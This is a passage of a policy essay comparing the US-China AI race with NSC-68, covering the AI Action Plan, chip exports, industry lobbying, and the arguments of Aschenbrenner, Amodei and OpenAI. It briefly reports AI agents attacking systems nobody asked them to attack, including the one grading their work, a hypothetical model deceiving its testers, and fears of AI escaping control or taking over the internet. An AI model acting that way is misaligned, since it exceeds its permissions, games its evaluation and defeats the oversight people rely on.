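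The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) comes closest to defining victory when it claims that the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. An ecosystem here means the whole industry, from chips and data centers to models, applications, and the customers who build on them. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and one of the plan's three signatories, said more simply that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's".

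The plan has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. It proposes faster permits for data centers and chip factories, a larger electric grid, more use of AI in government and industry, and training for electricians and other skilled workers. The table lists some of the measures most directly related to the rivalry, with the White House's reasons for them.

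| Measure | Reason given | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules | Companies innovate faster without red tape | Markets |
| Support open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify | They could become the world's standard in business and research | Markets, some security |
| Export complete packages of American chips, models and software | Otherwise other countries will turn to rivals | Markets and security |
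| Enforce chip controls and extend them to parts of chipmaking machines | Advanced chips make new military capabilities possible | Security |
| Test American and foreign models for dangerous abilities | AI may help with cyberattacks and with biological or other weapons | Security |
| Buy only models free of "top-down ideological bias" | AI will shape how Americans learn and get news | Values |

The case for winning is mostly economic, and much of the rest concerns security. The introduction, which explains why the country must win, mentions neither democracy nor China. It promises new drugs and materials, well-paid jobs and "a new golden age of human flourishing". Its Cold War comparison is to the space race, which the United States won without defeating another country's system of government.

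Later in the Action Plan, the White House said it wanted leading open models "founded on American values" and promised to "counter authoritarian influence" in international bodies. It also asked a government laboratory to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. But much of the passage on values concerns a domestic dispute, with officials instructed to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity programs from a federal guide to AI risk. The Trump administration was using free speech partly to distinguish itself from its predecessor, whereas NSC-68 had invoked freedom to set the United States apart from its enemy.

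The plan would offer American technology to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". Buyers must meet American security requirements, but the plan does not require them to be democracies. Schaub's objection to NSC-68's broad use of "free world" would not apply to the plan, because the White House did not claim that these countries were free.

The hawks Dodge and Hochberg complain that the plan "lacks geopolitical perspective" and names China only twice, neither time in connection with Beijing's political goals. The plan does use the word "China" only twice, but "Chinese" appears more often, and one heading is about countering Chinese influence. Dodge and Hochberg also think the administration was wrong to suggest, in a later defense strategy, that the two countries could reach a "decent peace", because they believe the two governments want incompatible world orders. This view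 is closer to Nitze's than the White House's was.

Two of the plan's aims conflict. The White House wanted to stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment", but it also wanted American companies to release strong open-weight models, which anyone could download, including Chinese companies. The plan calls these models "essential for academic research" and leaves the decision about releasing them to their developers. Setting the world's standard may well be worth giving a rival some help, but the plan does not weigh that benefit against the help.

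### Selling chips to the rival

Whether to sell China chips depends heavily on what winning means. Selling advanced chips to Chinese developers helps China if the goal is to reach AGI first, but if the goal is market share, the sales earn money and keep customers dependent on American products. Transformer reported that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Sacks made the related argument that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, had dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction".

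Sacks's argument has force because a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market. But the benefit of selling arrives slowly, while China can use the chips immediately. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the American hold on key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years, and they want to use that time to deny China as much as possible. (By their own account, Claude largely wrote the section with this figure, and its developer, Anthropic, supports the controls.) Someone who expects a long commercial contest could reasonably favor selling, but anyone who expects AI to become decisive within five years should care more about the chips China gets now.

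Chips also became a bargaining tool. According to Froman's *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, China responded to American pressure in October 2025 by claiming control over exports of foreign products containing as little as 0.1 percent Chinese heavy rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Trump threatened to cancel a meeting with Chinese leader Xi Jinping and impose new tariffs. The two governments then agreed to a trade truce. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the earlier rules allowed, to approved customers in China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

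That condition fits poorly with a struggle for the survival of free societies. A payment to the Treasury does not reduce the danger if the chips would give a hostile government dangerous military power, and if they would not, the security case for the original ban was weaker than its supporters had said. A government can consistently sell some chips and withhold better ones, and the administration did keep some controls, but it was treating the question as one of how much to charge and how advanced the chips could be. NSC-68 offers no guidance on such choices because by 1950 the United States sold the Soviet Union very little that it could threaten to withhold.

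Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, also questions the value of a lead. Sacks estimated in 2025 that China was perhaps three to six months behind. If both countries reach AGI within half a year of each other, Froman asks, what could the winner do in that time to put itself in a categorically different position? Those who fear a decisive advantage would answer that AI might by then be improving itself quickly. The Action Plan does not depend on that possibility, but it also does not define when the race would be won. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) points out that people could at least recognize when they had beaten Hitler to the atomic bomb or put a man on the moon.

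### Who promoted the race

American talk of an AI race grew after July 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Transformer follows the companies that took it up, and their reasons for doing so varied with their business:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his organization needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".
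- Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, now Meta, told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.
- Palantir and Scale AI, which sell software and data services to the military, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale received a deal worth $249 million in 2022. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.
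- Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill of 2024 requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman later launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry.

Several of these companies had ties to the Trump administration. Michael Kratsios, another signatory of the Action Plan, had been a managing director at Scale AI, and Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund.

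Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described the incentive as "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Companies cited the race to argue for more regulation of exports, less regulation of AI, and both chip bans and chip sales. Officials therefore learn very little about what to do from the claim that America must win. They learn more by asking which policy a speaker is using the race to support and what the speaker would gain from that policy.

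Transformer discloses a stake of its own. Its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also paid for work at RAND and at a Georgetown research center, two institutions that helped shape Biden's China policy. The article draws on a forthcoming paper, and one of that paper's authors calls a race toward decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". The article therefore comes from one side of the debate, but the contracts and campaign money it lists are matters of record.

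Nitze's group also wrote to win funding, and its members probably believed what they wrote. But they were officials seeking a larger budget for their government, and they would not be selling it the weapons. The AI companies have a more direct financial interest, so their claims about China need more independent checking, although that interest does not make the claims false. Some executives have given much fuller reasons in essays on democracy and powerful AI than their lobbying suggests.

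### The security reasons

People with no commercial interest in AI also argue that democracies must win the race. Sean Durns, a foreign affairs analyst, writes in the Washington Examiner's *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race* that China is the most technologically advanced police state in history. He fears that it would use AI to find military targets faster, spread disinformation and extend its surveillance far beyond its borders. He was responding to Jensen Huang, the head of the American chip company Nvidia, who had said that it "does not matter" which country wins. On this point, Nvidia's interests diverge from the security argument.

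Durns's fear about surveillance is the part of the argument closest to NSC-68, because it links how a government treats its own people to what it might do to others. China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, shows what the government will do with surveillance tools at home, but not whether it would impose them on foreigners. China could also sell these tools to foreign governments that want them, without conquering anyone.

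The evidence on cyberattacks is more concrete. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. The tool did 80 to 90 percent of the work without human direction, and about four of the attacks succeeded. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a newer model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Dodge and Hochberg ask what adversaries will do when their own models can find such flaws.

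A lead is worth having because it gives defenders time to repair their software. But the attackers of 2025 used an American model, so a lead protects a country only if its companies also control who uses their best systems and keep thieves from copying them. The Action Plan acknowledged part of this problem by calling for high-security data centers for military and intelligence work.

### The September summit

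In September 2026 Trump received Xi for a state visit, their second summit of the year. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the two agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" (*China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability*, 2026). The White House fact sheet used the phrase "fair and reciprocal relationship". Neither phrase fits NSC-68's account of a struggle between freedom and slavery.

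On AI, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue about risks and benefits, with a meeting due by November, and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, and that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each government would have to tell the other. Until the governments settle this, the channel can do little more than put the right officials in touch.

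Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on the channel in the talks before the summit. Months earlier, he had written that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". The two positions are compatible, because rivals can face the same danger. NSC-68 put the buildup before serious talks, whereas Trump opened the AI dialogue during the race and asked for no change in the Chinese system.

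Most of the visit was about trade. The governments promised to keep working on tariff cuts for $30 billion of goods, and China agreed to buy at least 10 million metric tons of American coal, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They extended the trade truce by two months and left technology restrictions, tariffs and rare earths for the next round. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

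Trump still seemed to want to win the AI race. Berkowitz notes that he had called beating China the main thing that matters in AI. The administration was competing with China for markets, restricting some technology and bargaining over the rest, while talking to China about accidents. Large trading powers ordinarily behave this way, but it is very different from following NSC-68's rule that a defeat of free institutions anywhere is a defeat everywhere.

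### The "Super Intelligence Force"

On 4 October 2026, a few days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent among its members. Trump chose Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it, which suggests that he saw AI partly as a security problem.

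The task force plans to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure, as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). This list suggests a wider purpose, since consumer and religious groups can contribute far more on how AI is affecting Americans than on how to outpace China. Nitze's group had consulted a handful of scientists and executives in secret and left public opinion for later, whereas Trump's task force was to hear from the public at the start. It was also to hear from AI companies, which had the most to gain from calling AI a race.

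## The case from AI developers that democracies must lead

Companies have cited China to support opposite policies, and a few people who build AI have argued at length that democracies must get the most powerful systems first. The fullest versions of this argument come from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. OpenAI sent the White House a shorter, more practical version in 2025. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both expected AI to surpass people at most intellectual work within a few years, and their arguments would be much weaker if that were decades away.

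### Aschenbrenner's argument for a wide lead

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI until the company dismissed him in April 2024. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. He measured AI progress in "effective compute", which combines the computing power companies use for training with gains in the efficiency of their methods, and estimated that it was growing roughly tenfold a year. If that continued, he thought AGI was plausible by 2027. *Summary of Situational Awareness* describes AGI as AI that could do any remote job. He thought millions of copies could then do AI research around the clock and produce superintelligence about a year later.

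From there he reasoned as follows:

1. Superintelligence would decide wars, because it would compress decades of military research into a few years. Aschenbrenner compared this to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with far newer weapons destroyed much of Iraq's army in a ground war of 100 hours.
2. A dictator who had it might never lose power. Soldiers and police can refuse orders or join a coup, but robots and surveillance systems built to obey would not.
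3. China could get there first. It can build power plants quickly, and it could steal what it had not invented.
4. A narrow American lead would be dangerous even if the United States won. With two months in hand, developers could not stop to fix a safety problem. With two years, they could "cash in" part of the lead.
5. The laboratories therefore needed military-grade security, and by about 2027 or 2028 the government would have to run the work itself, with the companies as partners or contractors.

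He thought an early treaty with China would be unstable because a country that broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months. He proposed that the United States instead offer terms once it was clearly going to win. China would give up its own attempt to build superintelligence and accept rules against its spread, and in return it would share the peaceful benefits and keep its independence.

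The military claim in the first step needs the most support. The weapons used against Iraq already existed in large numbers, while a country two years ahead in AI would still have to manufacture what its systems designed. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) makes this point about drones, which need minerals, factories and trained units as well as software. Aschenbrenner expected robots to speed up manufacturing too. If they don't, a lead of a year or two might give a country much better cyberattacks and weapon designs, but not large numbers of the new weapons.

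*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that this kind of argument helps create the danger it describes, because governments are more likely to race if they treat AI as a matter of national survival. The risk is real, but it does not show that Aschenbrenner was wrong about China, whose government had published its plan to lead the world in AI seven years before he wrote.

Aschenbrenner also had a financial reason to persuade others that AI would soon be decisive. He founded an investment fund that bets on AI, and by mid-2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion, although this meant he was risking money on his own forecast.

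### How his forecasts have fared

His forecast of the technology has held up well so far. AI could not do every remote job by December 2026, but he had given it until 2027. The feedback loop he described also seems to have begun. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

He was also right that China would stay close behind, but partly wrong about how. In 2024 he warned that American laboratories would leak their key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) gives other reasons for China's progress: talented researchers, smuggled chips, rented computing power outside China, and "distillation attacks". In these attacks, Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts, collect an American model's answers and train their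 own models on them. Securing a laboratory does little to stop this, because the copying happens through the product the company sells.

The government project had not appeared by December 2026. The White House had formed a task force, but private companies still built the leading systems and decided when to release them. The date Aschenbrenner gave has not passed, so his forecast could still prove correct.

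### Amodei's entente strategy

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, is mostly about the diseases AI might cure and the poverty it might end, but its section on government is less hopeful. Amodei saw no reason to think AI would naturally favor democracy, since it could improve propaganda and surveillance as easily as medicine. He concluded that democracies would have to secure a good outcome themselves.

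Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. The coalition would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to achieve military superiority, and it would offer a share in AI's benefits to a growing number of countries in exchange for supporting its effort to promote democracy. This would isolate its adversaries until they preferred accepting the same bargain to competing. Amodei hoped the result would be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

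The entente leaves China a place, but on terms the coalition sets once it is ahead. Besides safety from attack, the coalition wants China to join a campaign for democracy. A government could accept limits on its weapons and still refuse to join a campaign that might end its own rule.

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, MIT physicist Max Tegmark argues that the strategy would harm American security, whatever one thinks of its ethics. He thinks nobody knows how to control superintelligence, so no human would win a race to build it. If he is right, it matters very little which government is ahead at the end. Amodei's position depends on the belief that careful developers can keep such systems under control, and he has said that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe this.

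In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the American frontier, at lower cost. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this made export controls more important. He expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and thought training it would take millions of chips. If China could get those chips, the result would be a "bipolar world", in which China might put more of its talent and industry into military uses and take a commanding lead. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, and they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He added in a footnote that the aim was to deny authoritarian countries military dominance, and that everyone should share in the medical and scientific benefits.

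This was a firmer prediction than the entente essay had made, and later events seem to count against it. Anthropic's 2026 paper cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia that year. Yet it puts American models only "at least several months" ahead. Anthropic attributes the small lead to loopholes in the controls and has specific evidence for them, including a criminal case over $2.5 billion worth of diverted servers. The loopholes may well explain much of why the lead is so small. But Amodei had argued in 2025 that DeepSeek's performance did not mean the controls had failed, and if loopholes can explain every Chinese success, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against the controls. A useful test would be whether the gap widens after the government closes the loopholes.

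### Amodei's turn toward slowing down

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 piece about AI's risks, Amodei still put the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize power, but he also listed democratic governments and AI companies. According to The Decoder, his central demand was that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic opponents. He also gave democracies' lead a new purpose, arguing that chip controls could delay autocracies by a few years and that democracies could "spend" that time building AI more carefully.

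Anthropic's paper of May 2026 called for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It recommended tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and exports of American AI. It also warned that a close race would push companies to skip safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic supported safety talks with Chinese experts but thought they would go best while the United States had a large advantage.

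By September Amodei wanted to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons. AI was speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including the one grading their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

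- Each leading company would give outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they could check its safety work.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government permission where antitrust law stood in the way.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei was still concerned that China could "militarily dominate democracies" if it led in AI, according to Bauschard, who also reports his view that American companies could slow down only by the amount of their lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China. China's Foreign Ministry called his warning "fearmongering", according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call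 to curb China's AI development* (Associated Press, 2026).

In November Amodei still considered a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposed a law with five elements, including a speed limit to keep AI from taking over its own development entirely (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). In December he said he could support a pause if China joined and each country could verify that the other had stopped (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). He doubted that such an agreement would last, and preferred regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation (EconoTimes, 2026, *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*).

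Amodei fears Chinese dominance about as much as he did in 2024. But he has changed his estimate of how soon AI itself could become dangerous, which gave him a reason to want agreement with China before the United States gained the lead he had recommended.

Amodei's proposals would also help his company, Anthropic. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and action against distillation protects its product. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the industry and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) makes a similar charge, though a Chinese state newspaper has its own reasons for making it. But a slower pace could also cost Anthropic sales.

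### OpenAI's "democratic AI"

OpenAI sent its proposals to the White House on 13 March 2025, when the administration was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan. It contrasted "democratic AI", led by the United States, with the authoritarian AI of the Chinese Communist Party, and said the party was determined to overtake America by 2030. Citing DeepSeek, it warned that the American lead was "not wide" and was "narrowing".

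It made five main requests:

- Federal rules would override state AI laws for companies that worked voluntarily with the government.
- Export policy would favor countries that committed themselves to democratic AI and keep advanced American systems from China.
- Copyright law would let companies train models on protected works without permission.
- The government would help to build data centers and the power supply for them.
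- Federal agencies would adopt AI much faster.

OpenAI's moral premise was the freedom to use AI, which it wanted to protect from both autocrats and "layers of laws and bureaucracy". This treats American state legislatures and the Chinese Communist Party as threats to the same freedom. A state law on AI may be bad, but elected representatives passed it, so opposing it in the name of democratic AI needs more explanation than OpenAI gave.

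The copyright request shows the company's own interest most clearly. The New York Times was suing OpenAI for training on its articles when OpenAI told the White House that America would lose the race without the right to train on copyrighted work. Chinese developers may ignore copyright, but the government could also have kept American companies competitive by making them pay for licenses at a rate it set. OpenAI did not say how large a lead America needed or how a lead would make AI safer, and it proposed no agreement with China.

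AI developers that make this argument have also partnered with or taken money from states that are not democracies. In May 2025 OpenAI began a program to help other countries build "democratic AI", and its first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. That September, Anthropic accepted an investment from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. Neither deal gave a Gulf ruler control over a leading model, but both companies were less strict about dealing with non-democracies than their arguments suggest.

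The authors differ most on what a lead is for:

| | Moral premise | Threat estimate | Lead sought | Use of the lead | Agreement with China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | No dictator should gain permanent power | AGI by 2027, superintelligence soon after | Closer to two years than two months | Safety work, then a settlement | Once America is clearly winning |
| Amodei, 2024–25 | Democracies should have the upper hand | Smarter-than-human AI in 2026–27 | A clear one, even if temporary | Military superiority and shared benefits | On the coalition's terms |
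| Amodei and Anthropic, 2026 | Elected governments should set the rules | China close behind, and AI that could escape control | 12 to 24 months | Deterrence, rule-setting, careful development | Safety talks now, a pause if verifiable |
| OpenAI, 2025 | People should be free to use AI | China overtaking by 2030 | None stated | Worldwide use of American systems | None proposed |

### What a lead could buy

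Suppose a developer has almost finished a very powerful system when it finds that the system deceives its testers, and fixing the problem will take a year. If a rival country is two years behind, the developer can stop for a year and still be ahead. If the rival is two months behind and the developer stops, the rival finishes first, perhaps with the same fault and fewer scruples. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, in February 2025 that nothing restrains either country when they are neck and neck.

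The political half of the argument is that democracies can correct their mistakes more easily. Any government with such a system will misuse it at some point. In a democracy, journalists can expose the misuse, courts can forbid it and voters can remove those responsible. In a dictatorship with automated police, perhaps nobody could do these things. Even someone who distrusts American leaders can accept this argument, because it requires only that their errors be easier to reverse than those of the Chinese Communist Party. It is a good argument if somebody is certain to build superintelligence soon and people can control it.

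A lead gives developers less time for safety work than the argument implies. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for this work would greatly reduce the danger, but he would let American companies slow only by the amount of their lead, which his company put at "at least several months". A lead of 12 to 24 months would cover the time he wants, but a country that used all of it for safety would be level with China just as the systems became most dangerous. A government that wanted to stay six months ahead to keep its military superiority could use only 12 months of an 18-month lead for safety.

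Anthropic's account of distillation suggests that slowing down might shrink the American lead less than Amodei's limit implies. If Chinese laboratories keep up partly by copying American models, they will have less to copy when American progress slows. They would then slow somewhat too, and part of the lead would remain. Amodei's limit treats Chinese progress as independent of American progress, which is hard to reconcile with his company's explanation of how China stays close.

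A lead is also hard to combine with an agreement to slow AI. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. If Salib is right, American negotiators could use a lead as leverage, but they would have to offer to give some of it up. Anthropic's paper describes a self-reinforcing lead that keeps growing, and does not specify how large a lead would be enough for the United States.

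### Whether a leader would slow down

American companies have led in AI since at least 2022, and for most of that time they used the lead to build faster. Amodei reasonably answers that the systems of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers would have learned little from a pause. Studying them for signs of such behavior, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But his answer also means that the lead did little for safety for several years, and that its value depends on a later decision to stop, when stopping would mean giving up far more.

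In September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators, and a day later Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company xAI is another competitor, wrote that "Dario is right". The two companies' promises were about inspection, which is necessary for a slowdown but does not itself slow development.

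The greater obstacle is that the companies also compete with one another. A two-year lead over China does not help Anthropic if OpenAI is two weeks behind. Amodei's plan addresses this through coordination among companies in democracies, which a government would have to permit or require. A lead over China makes such rules easier to pass because legislators can worry less about falling behind, but they would still have to pass them.

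Amodei also concedes that a leading company "accelerates the field", although he thinks its example pulls others toward better safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that its example also pulls them toward superintelligence, and that this is not worthwhile if even the best practices are inadequate. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, described similar pressure. He wrote that if he delayed his company's work, other companies' models would still develop, so he had no choice but to join the "cruel arms race" (quoted by Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*).

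### Who would control the system

Anthropic writes that the need for human enforcers has always limited authoritarian rule, and that AI may remove this limit. The same need limits elected leaders. A president who wanted to ignore a court or stay in office after losing an election would need soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and many would refuse. Automated systems could remove that protection in the United States as well as in China, and an election cannot restore it if the loser controls the systems. The claim that power is safer under governments that can be voted out therefore assumes that voters could still remove a government that had such AI.

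Aschenbrenner wanted the government in charge because it has courts, a chain of command and long experience with dangerous weapons, whereas a company's chief executive answers to very few people. But a secret government project would put the AI system under the president and hide it from most of Congress and the public. Amodei would keep private companies involved and forbid certain uses, above all mass surveillance and propaganda directed at a democracy's own citizens.

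The Defense Department tested that position in February 2026, when it demanded that Anthropic drop its contractual limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei refused, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use against the United States. The dispute did not match what people usually have in mind when they call AI safer under democratic control, because an unelected executive was deciding what the military could do and an elected government was punishing a company for declining to help with surveillance. People who trust Amodei's judgment may still be glad that he refused.

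American voters might not choose to race. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October 2026 poll in which 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. The pollsters did not ask whether respondents would slow down if China did not, and many might refuse. Still, a developer who justifies a lead by the accountability of democratic governments has reason to ask voters how they want that lead used.

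Most of the people such a lead would affect cannot vote in American elections. Liu wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI openly and cheaply, and that he especially did not want Anthropic to control it. Amodei's answer in 2024 was that the coalition would share the benefits more and more widely. But the coalition would choose the terms, and a country that disliked them could not vote it out.

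## Where the AI argument matches NSC-68 and where it does not

Most of the reasoning in NSC-68 reappears in the AI texts, although no single author uses all of it. The table compares NSC-68 with Aschenbrenner's essays, the writings of Amodei and his company, and the White House's Action Plan.

| | NSC-68, 1950 | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Amodei and Anthropic, 2024–26 | White House, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
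| Moral division | Free society against "slave state" | "The free world must prevail" | Democracies against autocracies | Absent from the case for winning |
| Permanent defeat | "the survival of the free world is at stake" | A dictator might never lose power | AI could remove the old limits on authoritarian rule | Absent |
| Special weakness of democracies | Open, slow decisions | Laboratories that leak secrets | Absent | Rules that slow companies |
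| Danger date | 1954 | AGI by 2027 | Smarter-than-human AI in 2026–27 | Absent |
| Shrinking lead | Strength "declining relative to the USSR" | Theft could erase it | Only "at least several months" | Absent |
| Talks only from strength | After a buildup | Once America "will decisively win" | In 2024, yes; by late 2026, talks now | Absent |
| Cost | Left out | A computing cluster worth $1 trillion | At least tens of billions of dollars for one system | No total |

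Aschenbrenner's argument is the closest to NSC-68. The White House used the slogan of a race but few of the reasons that Nitze's group gave for a buildup. OpenAI's submission falls in between. It draws a moral division, gives a date of 2030 and describes a lead as "narrowing", but it has no plan for talks.

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic make a stronger claim about permanent defeat than NSC-68 did. Chapter IX of NSC-68, which Drew reprints, allowed that a Soviet empire covering most of Eurasia might overextend itself and "spontaneously destroy itself from within", though it did not recommend relying on that. Past empires depended on soldiers and officials who might stop obeying, and Aschenbrenner and Anthropic think AI could end that dependence. If they are right, defeat would last longer than anything NSC-68 described, and even a modest chance of it would justify a large effort.

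The two arguments also differ on the supposed weakness of democracies. Nitze's group worried that free people decide slowly and may lapse into "a permanently open mind", waiting for evidence that a hostile power has become a friendly one. They proposed a reserve of strength large enough to allow for the delay. The White House and OpenAI wanted fewer rules instead, but overriding state laws takes some decisions away from elected legislatures rather than giving them time to decide.

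The two arguments also differ in who pays. NSC-68 left out the cost of its program, but everyone knew the government would have to pay for the soldiers and bombers. Private companies pay for most AI data centers, and much of what they want from the government is permission, such as faster permits or the right to train on copyrighted work. No budget director has to find the money, so nobody has the reason Truman had to send the argument back and ask for figures.

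### Counting bombs and counting chips

The CIA gave Nitze's group a forecast of how many bombs the Soviets would have in each of five years, and it proved fairly accurate. Aschenbrenner and Amodei forecast when AI would overtake people, which indicates when the danger might begin but not how strong China will be by then. China's strength would be harder to forecast than the Soviet stockpile was. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that researchers' tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong.

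*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months, which makes the contest look close. The figures come from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, so they are old, and they are based on users' votes for the better of two answers on a website. Percentage differences between the site's scores are hard to interpret because the scores have no natural zero, and ordinary users may not notice differences that matter in research or hacking. A lead measured in time is more informative. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated the lead at several months or more.

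Anthropic cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The gap between the computing power that the United States and China can use is probably smaller, because Chinese companies also obtain some American chips and rent computing power abroad.

If AI systems take over AI research, a country's progress may depend on how many of them it can run, and the American advantage in chips will matter more. That advantage will matter less if Chinese companies can go on copying American models. Judging by the gap between models alone, a reader would think the United States had nearly lost its lead, while the chips alone would suggest it had nearly won. NSC-68 gave its readers only the alarming side of the comparison, because it included a forecast of Soviet bombs but no figure for the far larger American stockpile.

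### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The Chinese government has said since 2017 that it wants to lead the world in AI by 2030. But there is little public evidence that it also wants to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate other countries.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this conclusion and agree that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also see less secrecy and looser control of technology than in the nuclear arms race. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race to superintelligence either, since it allowed Nvidia to sell H200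 chips to China.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as finding it plausible that AI will at some point let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely. But he disputes that China is already competing for such an advantage.

Some Chinese companies have very ambitious goals for AI. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI the company's primary objective, and Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek described his own work as part of an arms race. This doesn't show that the government has the same goals, although the Communist Party has more power than an American president to turn a company's goals into a government plan. A state project could also be secret, and the first Soviet bomb came years before American analysts expected it. But a crash program for superintelligence would need huge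 numbers of chips and very large data centers, which are hard to hide.

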